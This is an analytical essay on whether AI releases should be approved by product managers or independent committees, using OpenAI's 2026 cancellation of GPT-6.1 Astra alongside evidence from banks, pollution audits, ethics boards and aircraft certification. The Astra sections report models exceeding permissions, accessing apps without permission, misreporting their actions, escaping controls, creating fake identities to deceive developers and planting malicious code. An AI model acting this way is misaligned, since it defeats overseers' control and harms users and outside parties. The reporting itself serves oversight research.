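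If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their success rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Even with that imprecision, the test can identify a committee that approves files without real scrutiny, because it would catch almost none of the faults. The company should also include some files without faults, because a committee that objected to everything would catch every fault.

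The test covers only the faults its designer thought of. Adding 20 planted files to a committee's 200 real ones would also increase its workload by a tenth, and someone must reveal each planted file before the committee's decision on it affects a real product.

In a duplicate review, two panels judge the same file without talking to each other. Suppose each panel approves 80% of its files. If both chose at random, they would agree on 68% of the files (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the real panels agree on 80%, their agreement is closer to chance than to perfect, and a team's result depends heavily on which panel it gets.

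A company can use the same method to choose between approvers. The business-unit head and the committee each review the same 50 files and record their decisions before seeing the other's. If they disagree on five, the company can look at who had the better reasons and what happened after launch. If they agree on all 50, the committee probably adds little for models of that kind. The two might still disagree on up to about 6% of such files, and those could include the models that matter most. Both approvers may also be more careful than usual if they know about the comparison.

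### How OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders rarely learn what a company planned to release, but they did in September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the new model would have powered ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and handled harder tasks with less human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

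Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray writes that the model would go beyond its original task without asking for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that it accessed apps without permission.

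The two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and tells the user, the user may be able to restore them. If it deletes them and misreports what it did, the user may not find out until much later.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, including on "model laziness". She didn't say whether this improvement was connected to the faults, but it could be, since a model that has learned not to give up easily may also be slower to stop at the limit of what it's allowed to do. If so, a product team measuring completed tasks would have seen mostly improvement.

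GPT-6 Astra was a demanding standard for comparison. At the start of September, OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model to date. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether it was slightly worse than an unusually good model or dangerous by any standard.

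### Who cancelled it

Jain explained the cancellation to the press, but she may not have made the decision. The chief executive could have made it on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or the board's Safety and Security Committee could have made it. The managers responsible for the product could also have withdrawn it themselves after seeing the results.

Each possibility would support a different conclusion about who should approve models. If the product managers withdrew the model, the case is evidence for the value of good testing but provides little evidence about independent approval. If they wanted to launch and the board committee stopped them, it is strong evidence for giving a committee a veto. If the chief executive accepted the advisory group's recommendation, it shows that advice can work when the chief executive is willing to listen, at least while OpenAI is under intense public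 scrutiny.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't show which of these happened. The company has not made public the scores, the level the model had to reach, any recommendation from the advisory group or any dissent. Its governance framework forbids releasing a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It is unclear from Jain's remarks whether somebody applied that rule or made a judgement outside it.

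The cancellation only briefly interrupted OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the related model GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on October 26 and includes tests for deceiving users and ignoring warnings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed on November 17. Compared with an October launch, users waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model. That delay was a real setback for OpenAI in such a competitive market, but a much smaller one than the word "cancelled" suggests.

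Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes that some of them missed last-minute improvements to the model, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). These testers were trying out the product rather than reviewing its safety, but a late change can also mean that safety reviewers approved a different version from the one the public gets.

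### The argument that OpenAI shouldn't decide

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but objects to a private company making such decisions at all. Companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, companies that are behind have a strong incentive to release a model that OpenAI would hold back.

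Jackson also objects to OpenAI in particular because its agents had repeatedly escaped its controls and attacked outside organisations. After the agents gained access to Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The cancellation is some evidence against the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch at an awkward time. Jackson answers the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt by arguing that many people in AI sincerely fear the technology and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of danger. But his main argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. One good decision can't show what the company, or a less careful rival, will do next time. The public also hears about only some decisions.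 OpenAI confirmed this one after a newspaper reported it, and there may be others, good and bad, that nobody reported.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra gives Jackson's argument more support. On the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, the model created fake identities to deceive developers, posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

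OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The model got a perfect score on the hacking exercises. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, it also produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The institute used different tests from OpenAI's, and the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so neither set of results disproves the other. Together, though, they work like a duplicate review. OpenAI's results alone gave good reason to think the new model was safer than the old one, but the institute's gave good reason to doubt it. An approver needs both sets before the launch, and the institute published its results more than three weeks after the launch.

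OpenAI agrees with part of Jackson's proposal. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Jackson goes further, because an institution that evaluates a model doesn't necessarily have the power to refuse it.

Government approval would have its own problems. In August, the Trump administration briefed some companies on a process for evaluating models before release. The companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even with a government veto, someone inside the company would still have to decide which models were ready to submit.

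### Other models held back in 2026

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It slowed development, paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

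OpenAI also paused training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on August 28. OpenAI then judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and released the model first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

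In its posts, OpenAI says "we" decided to pause training, resume it and release the model, without naming who made each decision. The company's rule for Critical models required some of the delay, so an executive and an independent committee who both followed it would have had to stop at the same point. They might have disagreed about whether the evidence was worrying enough to apply the rule, and about when the new safeguards were good enough to resume.

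OpenAI is clearer about who can interrupt a single training run or test. When automated monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company could measure the rule's effect quite easily by counting the alerts, the pauses and the missed deadlines.

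Stanciuc reports that by late September, after the August pause, OpenAI had also suspended the training in which its most capable models learn to use tools. On the day GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes resuming frontier training with stronger containment. Requiring safety documentation before a run continues would also create the record that outsiders lack for August, provided each document named the person who accepted it.

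Anthropic restricted Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. In June, the company released a safer version, which product executive Dianne Penn described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". Her comment doesn't show who approved the restriction, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer apparently make such decisions.

Google also limits access to its most capable cyber model. Futurum Group concludes that all three companies independently decided to restrict their strongest cyber configurations to vetted users. The decisions may not have been entirely independent, since each company could see what its rivals were doing and all faced pressure from governments and customers, but companies with quite different approval arrangements still adopted similar restrictions. Who approves a release may not matter much when a danger is easy to demonstrate and the company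 can still sell the model through a limited release. It probably matters more when the evidence is disputed or the only safe option is to cancel the launch.

These cases also show how narrow the range of decisions has been. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to partners first and slowing some of them, but neither was stopping. In February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Even an independent internal committee can't remove that problem, because it has no authority over competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* similarly notes that such pauses have no outside referee.

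### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has published clearer evidence about how a committee affects AI work, though at the research stage. Researchers who apply to a major AI funding programme at the university can't receive the money until they complete its Ethics and Society Review. They write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and it can ask for further discussion before the money is released.

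In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were possible harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dangerous uses of the results, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

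A refusal rate would not have measured this influence, because the panel's purpose was to improve projects. But the 58% comes from the researchers' own accounts. Some may have answered favorably because the panel would judge their next grant. Others may have credited it with changes they would have made anyway, or overlooked changes they made while writing the statement. Stanford had no comparison group of similar, unreviewed projects, and the survey doesn't show whether the changed projects caused less harm.

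For AI companies, the result supports involving outsiders early, while changing the plan is still cheap. It is weaker evidence that companies would respond the same way six weeks before a launch, when a change could cost millions of dollars. Stanford also didn't test whether the same questions would have had the same effect if the head of each laboratory had asked them.

### Interviews with people who do the work

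Interviews can help explain why a review changes less than its rules suggest. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to express their concerns in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. These conditions made it personally risky for them to raise problems.

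Engineers outside ethics teams describe similar limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, partly because of company incentives and their own insecure positions. Many had already spotted the problem, so better training in doing so would not have helped them much.

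*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems and a survey of 435 auditing tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but they are less useful for discovering harms or getting someone to act on the findings.

All three studies suggest that an approver needs protection and authority as well as expertise, which favours someone who doesn't depend on the product's managers. But people with bad experiences may be more willing to give interviews, and a few dozen accounts can't show how common a problem is. The studies also don't compare companies that use business-unit sign-off with similar ones that use committees, so they can't show that moving the decision to a committee would solve the problems interviewees described.

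A company could collect better evidence from its staff by asking every reviewer and tester after each release whether they had a serious concern and what happened to it. The answers would need to go to someone outside the product's management, such as internal audit. If testers reported 30 serious concerns in a year and only ten appeared in the committee's records, the company would know that most were not reaching the people who could act on them.

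## Evidence from banks, audits, research ethics and aviation

The effect of a second approver is easier to measure at banks than at AI companies, because banks make thousands of similar decisions a year and learn fairly soon which ones were wrong. Pollution audits, research ethics review and aircraft certification add evidence about who should choose, pay and protect a reviewer.

### A second signature on mortgages

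Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. If these two figures together showed a low enough risk, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. The remaining applications, about 11%, also needed a risk manager's approval.

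The two approvers had opposite incentives. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults. The risk managers worked from the documents the loan officer sent and didn't speak to borrowers. One risk manager rejected an application for a loan to buy an old house. The house clearly needed repairs, but the application left out the repair costs, which the applicants' income couldn't have covered.

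Berg compared loans just on either side of the line. Comparing all the loans would be misleading, because the bank sent the riskier ones to the risk managers. From May 2009, for loans worth 90–100% of the home's value, a loan officer alone could approve one rated 5, but one rated 6 needed a risk manager. Before then, neither rating needed a risk manager. The table shows how many of these loans defaulted within two years, using figures from slides Berg presented in Chicago.

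| Rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (loan officer alone) | 4.36% (loan officer alone) |
| 6 | 14.15% (loan officer alone) | 2.54% (loan officer and risk manager) |

Before borrowers with the worse rating needed a risk manager's approval, they defaulted more often than borrowers with the better rating. Afterwards, they defaulted less often.

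The economy was also improving, and defaults among loans with a rating of 5 fell by 53% with no risk manager involved. If defaults among loans with a rating of 6 had fallen by the same proportion, about 6.6% of those loans would have defaulted. The actual default rate was about 61% lower than that. Berg's full analysis, which adjusts for differences between borrowers, gives a similar result, and the published version, Berg (2015), reports a reduction of more than 50%.

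The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so Berg doesn't attribute it to the risk managers knowing more. The risk managers had much the same information as the loan officers, and a reason to look for problems in it. They approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Some of the benefit may have come from loan officers preparing applications more carefully because they expected a second reader. The default rates don't separate this from the effect of rejections.

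A bank that refuses every loan has no defaults, so fewer defaults don't necessarily mean better decisions. Berg estimates that about 5% of the loans near the cutoff would have defaulted without a risk manager, compared with 2.5% with one. If the risk managers rejected a fifth of applications, the rejected loans must have had a default rate of about 15% to explain the difference, which is the figure Berg gives. But loan officers' applications led to a loan about a third less often when a risk manager was involved. If rejections accounted for that whole drop, the default rate among rejected loans would be 10%.

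Those rates cover two years, so between 5% and 7.5% of the rejected loans would have defaulted in a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on loans like these, which leaves an annual loss of roughly 1.5% to 2.3%. Its profit margin was about 1%, so the rejections probably saved the bank money, though less than one would estimate from the default rates alone.

The bank had an implicit understanding with its risk managers that they would accept a certain share of applications, which limited the danger of their being too cautious. An AI company could hardly set such a quota for its most dangerous models, because in some years none of them might be safe to release.

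The study covers one bank and one product, during and just after a financial crisis. It tests one arrangement, in which a single specialist with a veto reviews each case after the salesperson has approved it. It provides good evidence for requiring a second approval, but little evidence about whether a committee of seven would do better than one risk manager.

### Loan officers who changed the numbers

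Paying people for volume can lead to lax approvals, which a second signature is meant to prevent. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined a large European bank where software rated each consumer loan applicant from 1 to 24 and automatically rejected anyone below a cutoff. Loan officers couldn't overrule it, but they could change the data and try again. Their bonuses depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether borrowers repaid.

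In one application for €4,000, the loan officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The application was rated 12, one step worse than the 11 needed to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, and the application failed. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

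The researchers had records of 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. Until the end of 2008, the cutoff was 14. Loan officers rated an application an average of 2.09 times when the first rating was 14, which just passed, and 3.23 times when it was 15, which failed. In January 2009, the bank moved the cutoff to 11, and the jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff. Officers averaged 1.93 attempts after a first rating of 11 and 2.76 after a 12.

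Among loans that finished exactly at the new cutoff, 10.11% defaulted within a year if the officer had tried more than twice, compared with 7.83% of the rest. Some of these officers may have been correcting honest mistakes, but if all of them had been, the two groups should have defaulted at about the same rate. Two steps above the cutoff, where officers had less to gain from changing the data, there was practically no difference between the groups. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed one another quickly, which leaves little time to check a document.

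The study's later version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), calculates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit relative to shareholders' money) by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

NVIDIA's tiers have a similar weakness, because a team's description of its own model can determine who must approve it. The bank's official systems kept only the final attempt, but one risk management system stored every attempt, generally without the loan officers knowing. With little effort, an AI company could likewise keep every version of a scoring form and have someone outside the team examine any model whose score fell just below the cutoff after an edit.

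Berg's mortgage study had to account for the same behaviour, because officers could avoid the risk manager by improving an applicant's rating. When he classified loans by the data officers first entered, the estimated reduction in defaults shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the estimate became less certain.

### Risk officers and committees at large banks

A risk manager who rejects a mortgage is dealing with one case, whereas chief risk officers and board risk committees oversee a whole bank. The evidence on these officers and committees is mixed.

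In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength and independence of each group's risk management, using factors such as the risk officer's importance within the organisation and the quality of the board's oversight. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, smaller share-price losses on their worst days, and better returns. Higher scores were also associated with lower risk from 1995 to 2010.

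A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, without the officer causing it to avoid them. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banking groups that had taken large risks before the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and a bad experience didn't lead them to strengthen it more than others did. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole pattern, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that separating the two explanations is very difficult.

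The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a more direct test. It led to rules that required American banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already had the committee or officer. Risk fell in both groups after the law, but no further at banks that had to add a committee than at those that already had one. Share prices became more volatile at banks that had to add a risk officer, relative to banks that already had one.

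Only 14 banks had to add a committee and only four had to add a risk officer, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the apparent harm from risk officers may be due to chance. The law also changed much else about banking. Still, the result is a warning to any government that plans to require AI companies to have a safety committee. As Balasubramanyan and colleagues note, a bank can meet such a requirement by appointing people and giving them no power.

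They also summarise earlier studies with mixed findings. In one, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference. In another, banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives, contracts that can greatly increase a bank's losses. The researchers called this moral licensing, meaning that people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. It resembles the concern that engineers will be less careful once an ethics board exists.

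These findings can be reconciled, because reviewers seem to help when they have real authority over the decisions that create the risk, while a title alone may change nothing. The mortgage risk managers saw each risky application and could refuse it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, whereas the study of the 2010 law measured mainly whether the post existed.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

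Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested the effect of having factories neither choose nor pay their auditors.

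The old system worked badly. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. For one air pollutant, only 7% of their readings were above the legal limit, and 73% were just below it. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant at the same factories, 59% of their readings were above the limit.

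The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

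Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that didn't choose or pay them. This suggests that their incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill.

Pollution then also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings also strongly influenced the estimated fall in pollution, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

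The regulator's behaviour probably explains why only the worst polluters responded. When its inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, an honest assessment would not change what an AI company does if the company faced no consequences for ignoring it.

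The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients if they weren't randomly assigned.

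The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The state regulator gave them unusual help by approving the changes and taking part in the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which supports evaluations. Outsiders couldn't run a similar trial of AI assessors unless companies or a government gave up the power to choose the assessors.

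### Ethics committees in medical research

In many countries, an ethics committee must approve a medical study on people before it can begin. These committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, are probably the most familiar example of an independent group with a veto. They have existed for decades, and researchers have documented their delays and disagreements in detail.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes one low-risk study that was sent to the committees responsible for 43 clinics for American veterans. The study qualified for a fast review under federal rules, but only 10 sites gave it one. Another 31 insisted on a full review, one decided it needed no review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Two of those sites picked at random would have treated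 the study the same way only about 56% of the time.

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of the changes the committees requested were to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% of sites required a change to the substance or procedures. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

There is much less evidence on the benefits of ethics review. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found many studies of how American committees work and how much they vary, but few of how well they protect people. A broader review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015), found no controlled trial of review procedures among 198 articles. The articles tended to examine how committees were organised and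 how quickly they worked.

Research ethics committees may still protect people, but their effect is hard to measure. Nearly every hospital and university must use one, so researchers have no similar group of unreviewed studies for comparison. Serious injuries are also rare, and the committees' greatest effect may be to deter people from proposing dangerous studies.

An AI company that sets up a committee can expect the same imbalance in its records, because delays are much easier to count than prevented disasters. Executives who want to weaken the committee will therefore have better data to support their case. The veterans' study also shows that committees with a veto can still judge inconsistently, so a company with several review panels has reason to run duplicate reviews.

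### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aircraft certification lies between business-unit sign-off and independent review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would, but the company pays them and manages their careers.

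Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A congressional investigation of the aircraft later cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing this work said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Congress also ordered an expert review of the system. The panel published its report in February 2024, after studying more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting over 250 interviews. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its certifiers, and the panel thought this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

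The panel gathered evidence about pressure and culture but didn't compare Boeing's aircraft with similar ones that government staff had certified, so its report can't show how many faults in-house certifiers miss. Using government inspectors instead has drawbacks too, because they would know less about the design and might take much longer. One advantage of Boeing's arrangement over most AI companies' internal reviews is that the FAA can take back the authority it has delegated.

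### Which conditions carry over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most clearly to AI releases. A product executive whose bonus depends on launches has much the same conflict as a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending, and a reviewer with different incentives can see a problem in the same file. The temptation to adjust information near a cutoff should also carry over, since it can arise wherever a form has a cutoff and the person filling it in wants to be on the other side.

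Repeat measurements should work even better for AI than for pollution, because a second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model and need only allow for randomness in its answers. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the workload. Repeating a random fifth of a product team's tests would take fairly little work, although it wouldn't reveal a danger that the original tests never covered.

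An AI company would have too few release decisions to repeat Berg's comparison at the cutoff, which used 4,013 loans. If it sent ten models a year to its committee, it would need about 400 years to collect that many decisions. It also couldn't assume that models just above and below the cutoff were otherwise alike. Two mortgages with neighbouring ratings differ slightly in risk, but a model in NVIDIA's fourth tier and one in its fifth may do completely different things.

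Banks also get better feedback on their decisions than an AI committee would. A bank knows within two years whether a borrower has stopped paying, and its risk managers can learn from thousands of earlier loans. An AI committee could approve models for a decade without seeing the kind of catastrophe it exists to prevent, and its members could grow more confident without getting better at judging the danger. When harm does occur, people may disagree about whether the model caused it or whether the user would have done the same thing without it.

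The size of the worst mistake matters too. A bad mortgage can cost a bank roughly the value of the loan, and the bank can offset that loss with profits on good loans. The average result is therefore a sensible measure of success, and a reviewer who halves the number of defaults has done a good job even though many remain. If a single AI release could kill thousands of people, halving the chance of that would be valuable but might still leave far too much risk.

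The bank also lost money when borrowers defaulted, so its owners had good reason to support the risk managers. But much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In that respect AI is closer to the factories in Gujarat, where the neighbours breathed the smoke and better information helped mainly when a regulator was ready to punish the owner.

These differences are smaller for ordinary AI products than for frontier models. Companies such as Microsoft and Meta review many ordinary products each year. Many of these products are similar, and their more common faults, such as wrong answers or leaked data, often show up within months. A company could compare products just above and below one of its own review thresholds, much as Berg did with mortgages. It couldn't do this for the few models that might cause a catastrophe. For those models, the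 bank studies can show how incentives distort a decision, but they can't predict how much an independent approver would reduce the risk.
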